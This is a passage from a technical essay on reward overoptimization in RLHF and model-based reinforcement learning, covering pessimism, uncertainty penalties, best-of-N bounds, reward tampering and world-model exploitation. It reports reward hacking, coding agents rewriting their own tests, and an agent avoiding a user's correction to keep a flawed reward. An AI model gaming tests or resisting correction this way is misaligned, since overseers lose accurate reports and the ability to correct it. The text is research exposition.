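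The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution of the values that seemed plausible beforehand. When the prior and the errors are normally distributed, this multiplies each score by the true reward's share of the total variance, the same discount described for regressional error. For example, say two summaries both score 2, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first score's error has standard deviation 0.5, so its corrected value is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The second's has standard deviation 2, so its corrected value is 2/5 = 0.4. The second summary would need to score above 8 to beat the first. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the curse disappears, because each corrected value is the average true value given everything the chooser knows.

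If the prior or the assumed error size is wrong, some of the curse remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses a prior that is flatter than the true distribution. Suppose the summaries' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the prior assumes 1, and the error also has a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 then shrinks to 1, when the right value is 0.4. A mistake about the error size matters more for selection, because an uncertainty-aware reward depends on knowing which scores are unreliable. If developers believed that both scores in the first example were equally precise, they would shrink both to 1.6 and have no reason to prefer the reliable one.

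### Pessimism and coverage

*Pessimism* doesn't need a prior. It ranks each option y by a lower confidence bound, r̂(y) − Γ(y), where r̂(y) is the estimated reward and Γ(y) is a margin that is meant to be at least as large as the error. If every margin is large enough, the pessimistic choice ŷ satisfies

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y\*) − Γ(y\*) ≥ r(y\*) − 2Γ(y\*),

where r is the true reward and y\* is the best option. The loss is at most 2Γ(y\*), so it depends only on how well the data pin down the value of the best option. Large errors elsewhere do no harm. Somebody who simply picks the highest estimate can lose Γ(y\*) + Γ(ŷ), and tends to pick options whose errors are large.

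Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied this argument to rewards learned from human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an output. After n comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ\* − v)‖,

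where C is a constant that depends on the range of rewards, φ\* is the best policy's average feature vector and v is any fixed reference vector. The matrix Σ summarizes how the features differed between the two outputs in each comparison. (If the comparisons never varied some feature, Σ has no inverse, and the theorem uses a slightly adjusted version.)

The last factor expresses the coverage condition. It is small if the comparisons often varied the features that distinguish the best policy from v, and very large if they rarely did. The data don't have to cover bad policies.

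Under this condition, the plain estimate can still fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which the policy that trusts the estimate has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

Suppose, as a simpler example, that labelers compare two good summaries thousands of times. They compare a third summary, whose true reward is one point lower, with one of the first two only once. The third summary has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, raising its estimated reward always lowers the training loss, so the estimate ends up at the highest value allowed and the policy chooses that summary. More comparisons between the first two summaries don't help. A pessimistic policy avoids the third summary because a single comparison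 leaves its reward very uncertain, but it would also avoid that summary if it were the best of the three.

The reference vector v matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If every summary shares some feature, no comparison can determine that feature's weight, so measuring uncertainty relative to zero instead of v would make every summary look extremely uncertain. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to a feature vector that is common in the data. They note that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly for a neural network, and regard penalties for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute.

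### Why best-of-n gets worse, and a sampler that doesn't

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues studied the same problem when the reward model is fixed and developers can only choose among sampled answers. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and let R be the largest possible reward. Coverage, written C, is now the average density ratio of the good policy one hopes to match. Their Theorem 3.1 says that, apart from a constant factor, best-of-N loses at most

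R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε

compared with that policy. The first term falls as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the draws. The second term rises. Best-of-N can make answers up to N times as likely, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows its average error to grow to √N times ε.

With R = 1, C = 2, ε = 0.01 and constants omitted, the two terms add up to 0.95 for 10 draws, 0.19 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. The bound for 10,000 draws is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

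Tuning N is only a partial solution. Theorem 3.2 shows that, for every N, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses roughly ε^(2/3) or more. Reducing the reward model's typical error, ε, by a factor of 1,000 therefore improves the best guarantee only by a factor of about 100. This happens because N sets both how many answers the search examines and how strongly it selects among them.

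The proposed alternative separates the two. It draws N answers and finds a cut-off λ at which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1. It then goes through the answers in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The result approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty of strength β, whose density ratio rises only linearly with the score. No answer becomes more than about R/β times as likely, however large N is. By Theorem 4.1, once N is large enough the loss is at most a constant times

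√C · ε + βC + ε²/β.

With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C · ε up to rounding of the constants, and no method can guarantee a better rate. In the numerical example, they add up to 0.04 for any N above about 1,400. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

If the average error in the scores is small, only rare answers can have large errors, so *inference-time pessimism* limits how much more likely those answers can become. Despite its name, the method doesn't estimate how uncertain any particular answer's score is.

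The experiments used mathematics and science questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, with the pessimistic method first and best-of-8,192 second. Reward model size increases from 1.4 billion parameters on the left to 7 billion on the right.

| Test | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
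| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the table uses the best β for each case. It helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where it avoided the harm from best-of-8,192 but hardly improved on sampling a single answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that simple right-or-wrong scoring favours best-of-N, because the best policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers and the two methods have similar guarantees.

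As N grew, the proxy reward of the chosen answers kept rising under best-of-N but levelled off under the pessimistic method. The pessimistic method therefore selects less strongly, and it stays safe when developers add computing power.

### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

A reward model usually consists of a large language model that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, e, and a final layer that computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty of that sum as

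U = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum in M runs over all the answers in the reward model's training data, b sets the width of the interval, and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of training answers along a direction in the space of features. If 10,000 answers lie along one direction and 100 along another, an answer along the second is ten times as uncertain. Developers compute M⁻¹ once, so the estimate adds little work per answer.

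A theorem supports using U as a bound on the error, but only for infinitely wide networks and only with an added constant, which the method drops. The formula also treats the features as fixed, so it covers errors in the final layer's weights but not a failure of the earlier layers to represent that a summary is false.

AdvPO trains the policy to maximize reward under the worst final-layer weights within the interval. The same weights apply to every answer, so the worst case can't vary by answer. Let g be the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of a set of acceptable reference answers. The total penalty is b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), which penalizes the policy for moving its average features in directions that the training data rarely covered. The penalty for moving toward longer summaries is small if the training data contain plenty of long ones.

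*Laplace approximation* instead estimates uncertainty after ordinary training, by placing a normal distribution around the trained parameters that is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Parameters that the data barely constrain can then vary a lot, and so can the scores that depend on them. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied this to LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network, and subtracted from each score a multiple of its variance or standard deviation.

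One of their reinforcement-learning runs without any correction showed why some correction was needed. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy wrote "ensure quality and quality and quality" and similar phrases at length. The proxy reward was 7.1, but the gold reward was −0.9.

The experiment tested the penalties on best-of-n sampling, with a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Gold reward eventually fell with the ordinary proxy, and the penalties improved it considerably. The penalty grew as n increased, as it should if heavier selection finds answers unlike the training data. Because n determines the divergence from the original policy, a higher gold reward at the same n counts as more true reward for the same amount of selection.

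Developers can combine the same method with an ensemble, but the formula then assumes that the members share no errors.

Penalties can also discourage good answers. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models eliminated overoptimization in a summarization test, while using the ensemble's mean reward did not. The researchers suspected that the penalty kept the policy from exploring unfamiliar outputs, "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality".

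### Would a small change in the reward model reverse the update?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) begins with how a reward score affects training. In GRPO, an answer's advantage, A, is its reward minus the average for its group. Training makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

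For each answer they compute the smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip this sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the answer's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how large a change to guard against.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the other is at a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first answer's advantage falls to 0.3 and the second's falls to −0.5, so training discourages the second answer even though the reward model rated it above average. By the same formula, an advantage of −0.5 at a distance of 5 becomes +0.5. The SignCert-PO method can therefore encourage an unusual answer with a below-average score, which ordinary pessimism would never do.

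The next table compares win rates against human-written reference answers, as judged by a gold model. The ensemble had three members and a penalty on their variance. BSPO is Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported method.

| Task and policy | Before training | No correction | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
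| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. It helped most where ordinary training did badly, and made almost no difference for the 3-billion-parameter summarizer. The ensemble did worse than no correction on all four summarization policies, perhaps partly because its members were made smaller to keep the total size equal. Some results come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, so all the methods look better than they would in practice.

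In the summarization runs, SignCert-PO reached a higher gold reward than ordinary training did at its peak, and at a lower divergence, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers stayed near 60% under SignCert-PO but dropped toward chance (50%) under ordinary training. SignCert-PO added negligible computation.

With a very weak KL penalty (0.001), gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was trained on the least data, about 116,000 comparisons. Both findings suggest that the method filters out fragile judgments but doesn't supply good ones.

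### How closely does estimated uncertainty follow error?

All the penalties rely on the uncertainty estimate being high where the reward model's error is large. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this directly for ensembles in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained the copies on human comparisons of summaries.

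The ensemble's predictions were well calibrated. When it gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary about 70% of the time. But calibration doesn't show whether the ensemble's uncertainty indicates where its errors are. A penalty needs to target uncertainty that comes from a lack of data about a kind of summary (*epistemic* uncertainty), but a forecast of 50% may instead be exactly right because people are evenly divided (*aleatoric* uncertainty).

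Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and used its labels to train a new ensemble, so they knew the correct probability for each comparison. They then ranked the comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement and by its error. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.36. If the rankings behave like two correlated normal variables, then at a correlation of 0.36, about one in nine of the comparisons with the largest errors (the top quarter) would be in the quarter where the ensemble disagrees least. If the rankings were unrelated, it would be one in four.

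That may be enough to improve an average, but optimization searches for those exceptions. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles do work better when their members are pretrained differently. Their experiment didn't include last-layer or Laplace estimates, but those methods also start from one pretrained network. Dai and colleagues also warn that uncertainty estimates may generalize poorly to unfamiliar outputs, where a penalty is most needed.

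Ono and colleagues checked their measure against larger disturbances of the reward model. The rank correlation between Δ and how often the sign survived random changes to all the parameters was 0.72 and stayed stable during training. Answers with a larger Δ also agreed more often with the gold model. However, the 0.72 correlation shows how well Δ tracks the robustness of a judgment, and a robust judgment can still be wrong.

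### A mistake with low uncertainty

Suppose that the summarizer has four candidate summaries and that developers subtract the estimated uncertainty from the proxy reward.

| Summary | True reward | Proxy reward | Estimated uncertainty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Excellent, in an unusual format | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Repetitive nonsense | −1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
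| Heavily padded | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The penalty changes the winning output from the nonsense to the padded summary, raising the true reward from −1.0 to 0.2. This is an improvement, but the penalty has relocated the optimization pressure to an error with low uncertainty.

No other penalty strength does better. If the penalty is k times the uncertainty, the nonsense scores highest for k below 0.39 and the padded summary scores highest for any larger k, so the excellent summary never does. The plain summary can't overtake the padded one because both have the same uncertainty, so the penalty lowers their scores equally.

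With fewer draws, the list might not include the nonsense. In that case, the excellent summary wins if there is no penalty, and the true reward is 2.0. With k = 1, the padded summary wins and the true reward falls to 0.2, so the penalty that helped under heavy selection does harm here.

The reward for padding can easily have low uncertainty. If labelers slightly prefer long summaries in 100,000 comparisons, the data determine that preference precisely, and every method described above will assign it little uncertainty. Collecting more of the same labels reduces the uncertainty further. These methods measure how precisely the data determine what labelers choose, so they can't detect that those choices differ from what people want.

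### When the estimate becomes a second proxy

A policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus k times the estimated uncertainty can raise its score by writing better summaries, exploiting the reward model, or lowering the uncertainty estimate. Familiar phrasing and standard formats may lower that estimate without improving the summary.

In the normal model, penalizing uncertainty can reduce the true gain from selection. Suppose the uncertainty estimate has the same variance as the true reward but is unrelated to both the true reward and the error. With k = 1, the variance of the penalized score is three times that of the true reward instead of twice. The expected true gain from best-of-16 falls from 1.25 to 1.02 standard deviations, because part of the selection now favors summaries that look familiar rather than better ones. The chosen summary's estimated uncertainty is, on average, 1.02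 standard deviations below the mean.

The penalty reduces the pressure to exploit reward errors caused by missing data, provided the uncertainty estimate rises wherever data are missing. This covers repetitive nonsense and the third summary in the earlier example, which won its only comparison by luck. The penalty does not reduce the pressure to exploit errors caused by biased labels. It may increase the share of the policy's gains that comes from those errors, because it rules out the alternatives.

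Long training runs put more optimization pressure on the uncertainty estimate than best-of-n does, because every update can favour answers whose uncertainty is underestimated, such as a strange text that the network happens to map to familiar features. Developers could detect this by having people score some of the policy's outputs throughout training and checking whether the reward model's errors are still larger where the estimated uncertainty is higher. If that relationship weakens while the penalized reward keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting the estimate.

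Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask people about, which would correct the reward model rather than just avoid the areas where it is unreliable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with a Laplace approximation over the roughly 512 parameters of a reward model's final layer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) updates its estimate of the reward from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is in use. Both approaches add information about the goal, but choosing the right questions again requires knowing where the errors are. When Gleave and Irving let their ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

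## Does a learned world model prevent gaming or add a second thing to game?

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties change how a system scores an output. A *world model* predicts the results of an action, so a system can compare plans before acting. An agent can then evaluate predicted outcomes instead of pursuing a reward signal that it could tamper with. Developers can also train a policy inside the model, where practice uses few resources and accidents do no harm. In both cases, the system searches for plans that look good in a learned model that makes mistakes.

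### Judging outcomes instead of a reward signal

*Reward tampering* is interference with the process that produces the reward, such as editing the program that computes it. Coding agents that rewrite their own tests already do something close to this. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked which designs would give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it became.

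Write S_t for the state of the world at time t and Θ_t for the reward function in force at that time. An ordinary agent maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

which it can raise by bringing about better states or by replacing the reward function with a more generous one. In the alternative design, the agent at time k uses its world model to predict future states and scores them all with the reward function it has now:

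Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

A more generous reward function later on adds nothing to this sum.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the reward function at first favors rocks. Passing the user corrects the function, and stepping on either of two other tiles switches a reward between −1 and +1. The agent's best strategy depends on the design.

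| What the agent maximizes | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Reward as it will be computed at the time | Set both payments to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, allowing for how later changes will affect its own behaviour | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Accept the user's correction and collect diamonds |

Using the current reward function therefore removes the incentive to invent a more generous one, but an agent that plans around later changes still has a reason to protect a bad reward function from correction. The incentive to invent a more generous one is also removed only if the reward function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to look more cooperative.

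Tampering with the reward function's inputs needs a separate remedy. An agent rewarded for the diamonds its camera sees could tape a picture of a diamond to the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss a reward function that uses the agent's internal estimate of where the diamonds are instead of the camera image. A good world model would not treat the picture as a real diamond, so the trick would earn no reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the internal estimate correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function built for one would encourage the opposite behaviour with the other. An agent could also game the reward by reaching internal states that the reward function misinterprets.

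None of this corrects a reward function that rewards the wrong things. A summarizer that scored its planned summaries with its current reward model would gain nothing by editing that model, but it would still pad its summaries, because the model gives padded ones high scores. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave this problem open. They analyze what would maximize a given objective, and leave building and testing practical versions to later work.

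### Searching a model finds its mistakes

Even a perfect reward function can't help if the planner applies it to states that will never occur. Suppose a warehouse robot should deliver as many parcels per hour as possible, and its reward counts them exactly. Nine in ten of its possible plans use familiar routes and deliver 10 parcels an hour. The rest use unfamiliar routes and deliver 8. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their standard deviation is 0.2 parcels for familiar routes and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The robot picks the plan with the highest prediction.

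| Plans compared | Predicted parcels | Parcels actually delivered | Chance of choosing an unfamiliar route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 13% |
| 100 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 8.0 | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 14.5 | 8.0 | Nearly 100% |

This is the optimizer's curse again, with errors in the world model's predictions instead of the reward. As the robot compares more plans, the predicted reward of the plan it chooses rises, but the reward it actually gets falls.

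In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) saw the same problem with a simulated two-jointed arm. They recorded the arm making smooth, random movements and trained several kinds of model on the recordings. They used each model to search for a series of torques that would push an object to a target. The plans had similar predicted rewards under every model, but some did much worse when the arm carried them out. In the weaker models, the object moved without being touched, or the arm passed through it. The torques in these plans were also jerky, unlike anything in the recordings.

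To fix this, they trained a second network on the recorded torques. It turns a short code into a ten-step series of torques similar to the recorded ones, and the planner searches over codes instead of choosing torques directly. Combined with the team's own model, this method gave the highest real reward and the smallest gap between predicted and real reward.

Carey calls this an independent rediscovery of quantilization, with predicted performance in the world model as the proxy, but the resemblance is only partial. The planner looks for the single best code instead of picking at random among the good ones, and its objective has no penalty for unusual codes. Nothing limits how much more likely a given movement becomes, so the quantilizer's cap on harm doesn't apply. The method is closer to behaviour-supported regularization, since it searches only movements like those in the data but optimizes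 freely within that set.

### Winning a game that exists only in the model

A year later, in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent earns a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

One network learned from 10,000 recorded games of random play to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent had only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tried many settings of these parameters inside the learned world model and favoured those that kept the agent alive longest.

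In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. In others, it made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. The agent had unusually good access to those quirks because it received the predicting network's hidden state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory.

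Adding randomness to its predictions made the model harder to exploit. A *temperature* setting controls the amount of randomness, and the table shows average scores at five temperatures. For comparison, a policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
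| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent played nearly perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random in the real game. But at 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn and the result is not really a case of clever exploitation. The exploits that depended on particular movements are better evidence that search finds a model's errors.

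Randomness probably helps because a trick that relies on a precise response from the model stops working when the response varies. But too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn from, and the best temperature was clear only from scores in the real game. Developers who can't safely test in the real environment would have to guess it. Scores also varied widely between games (the standard deviation at a temperature of 1.15 was 556), so the exact best temperature is uncertain.

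### Penalizing plans that the model cannot predict

Another approach is to lower the reward wherever the model is unreliable. Researchers developed it mainly for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Two teams independently published versions of it, MOPO and MOReL, in 2020.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact expression for how much the model overrates a policy. Let G(s, a) be how much better the model's predicted next state is than the real one, on average, after action a in state s. "Better" here refers to the real reward that the policy would go on to earn from there. Then

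return in the model − real return = γ · Σ G(s, a),

where the sum is the expected total over the policy's steps inside the model. The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ as much as one now, and the sum discounts later steps in the same way.

Nobody knows G, but developers can bound it. Suppose that u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's error, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so G is at most u · r_max/(1 − γ). MOPO therefore trains the policy on the penalized reward

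r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a), with λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ).

A policy's penalized return in the model is then never higher than its real return. The policy π̂ with the highest penalized return also satisfies, for every other policy π,

real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λ · ε(π),

where ε(π) is the discounted total of u along π's path in the model. This holds because π's penalized return is at most 2λ · ε(π) below its real return, and π̂ does at least as well. As with pessimism about rewards, the loss depends on how well the data cover a good policy and not on errors elsewhere.

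The guarantee is useful only if the model is very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the highest possible return is 100. If u averages 0.01 along π's path, the permitted loss is 2 · 99 · 1 = 198, which is more than the highest possible return, so the guarantee is useless. If u averages 0.001, the permitted loss is about 20.

MOPO's actual penalty doesn't meet the theorem's condition either. Yu and colleagues trained several models that predict a range of outcomes and used the widest range as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tuned λ by hand. In the warehouse example, a robot comparing 1,000 plans would still choose an unfamiliar route about 73% of the time with a penalty of one standard deviation, and about 0.3% of the time with a penalty of three. The required penalty depends on how many plans the robot compares.

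*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead. It trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the pessimistic version of the model, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the policy stays forever and keeps receiving a large negative reward. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which MOReL forbids.

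If the model's error is at most α in every known case, a policy's return in the pessimistic model exceeds its real return by at most 2γ · r_max · α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors about the starting state. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this is again about 20 out of 100. The bound holds for every policy, so a more intensive search can't exceed it. But in practice, a case counts as known when four models agree on it, so a policy can exploit a mistake that all four share.

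### Did the penalties help?

Both teams used simulated walking robots. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with the same algorithm without the penalty on 12 sets of recordings, and MOPO scored higher on 11. The exception was a set of recordings of a one-legged hopper, some of them from an expert. On that set, MOPO scored 23.7, the version without the penalty scored 56.0, and imitating the recordings scored 111.9.

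They also tested whether a policy could learn tasks that differed from those in its data. In one, the policy had to use recordings of a simulated cheetah running to learn to make it jump. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809 for jumping, while MOPO reached 4,017 and the version without a penalty reached 2,971. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. MOPO reached 2,531, slightly above the best recording, while the version without a penalty reached only 14. A method that keeps a policy close to recorded behaviour would have struggled with both tasks, so a good model can be worth the extra risk.

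Kidambi and colleagues compared returns in the pessimistic model with returns in the real environment throughout training. The two rose together, and returns in the model never substantially exceeded real returns. Without the unknown region, real performance often fell after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model.

However, pessimism couldn't make up for poor recordings. MOReL scored 3,642 on the hopper and 6,028 on the cheetah with data from a partly trained policy, but 2,354 and 2,698 with the same amount of data from a random policy. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no offline method can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case, because it can't learn how well a good policy works from recordings that leave out what that policy would do.

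These penalties are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 overview, presents them as the usual protection against a model that wrongly predicts high rewards in unknown regions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version of HALT that ends the episode with no further reward. This deters a policy only where continuing would earn positive total reward. If every step carries a penalty for fuel use, for instance, the policy could earn more by ending the episode early.

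*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. Their guarantees cover errors in predicting what will happen, and a policy that scores well under a faulty reward function in familiar, predictable states receives no penalty.

### Why a perfect model made performance worse

If these penalties protect against model errors, a perfect model should give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. The table compares MOBILE, the best penalized method at the time, with RAVL, their own alternative. A score of 100 matches an expert. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" recordings were collected during its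 training, and "medium-expert" recordings combine the medium ones with recordings of an expert.

| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
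| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score collapsed in five of the nine cases, fell less in two and barely changed in the other two. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears, and any method that differs from MOBILE only in its penalty would give the same results.

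The explanation lies in how these methods estimate future reward. Because small errors accumulate, they run the model for only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. A separate network, the *value function* Q, estimates everything that comes later. Training repeatedly moves the estimate for each action toward

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is what the policy would do there.

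Suppose each run lasts ten steps. Some states are so far from the recordings that no policy can reach them before the tenth step. Training uses the values of these *edge-of-reach* states to update the values of earlier states, but the run always ends before the agent can act from an edge-of-reach state, so training never corrects that state's value. If the value is too high by chance, the policy heads for that state, and the error spreads backward through the other estimates.

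Sims and colleagues checked this in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics. The policy ended up ignoring the reward completely and heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states sampled, solved the problem. On the walking robots, exaggerated rewards in the learned model couldn't explain the runaway value estimates either. Those rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but the ones the agent collected in the model stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones.

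RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates differ most for edge-of-reach states, so those states get low values even when the dynamics are exact. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties mostly worked by accident, because model uncertainty is also highest far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states tend to be.

The evidence is strong for these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that policies never exploit model errors. Sims and colleagues note that the learned models for these robots are highly accurate. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had no value function, since the evolutionary algorithm used only its total survival time, and Mishra and colleagues' planner added up predicted rewards directly. The errors that the agent and planner exploited must therefore have been in the models. MOReL's experiments used a different planning algorithm from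 MOPO's, so the result may apply less directly to MOReL.

A system that plans in a learned model can therefore exploit its reward function, its model or its value estimates. In the cases that collapsed, the penalty on model uncertainty had suppressed errors in the value estimates, and a better model removed that protection. Developers who replace one component should test the whole system again, even if the new component is better in every respect.

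### Preparing for the worst plausible world

A more ambitious form of pessimism considers many complete world models at once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that assigns a probability to every model in a large set and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models and picks the policy for which that reward is highest.

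Suppose there are four models and the agent has a bold plan and a careful one.

| World model | Probability | Value of the bold plan | Value of the careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

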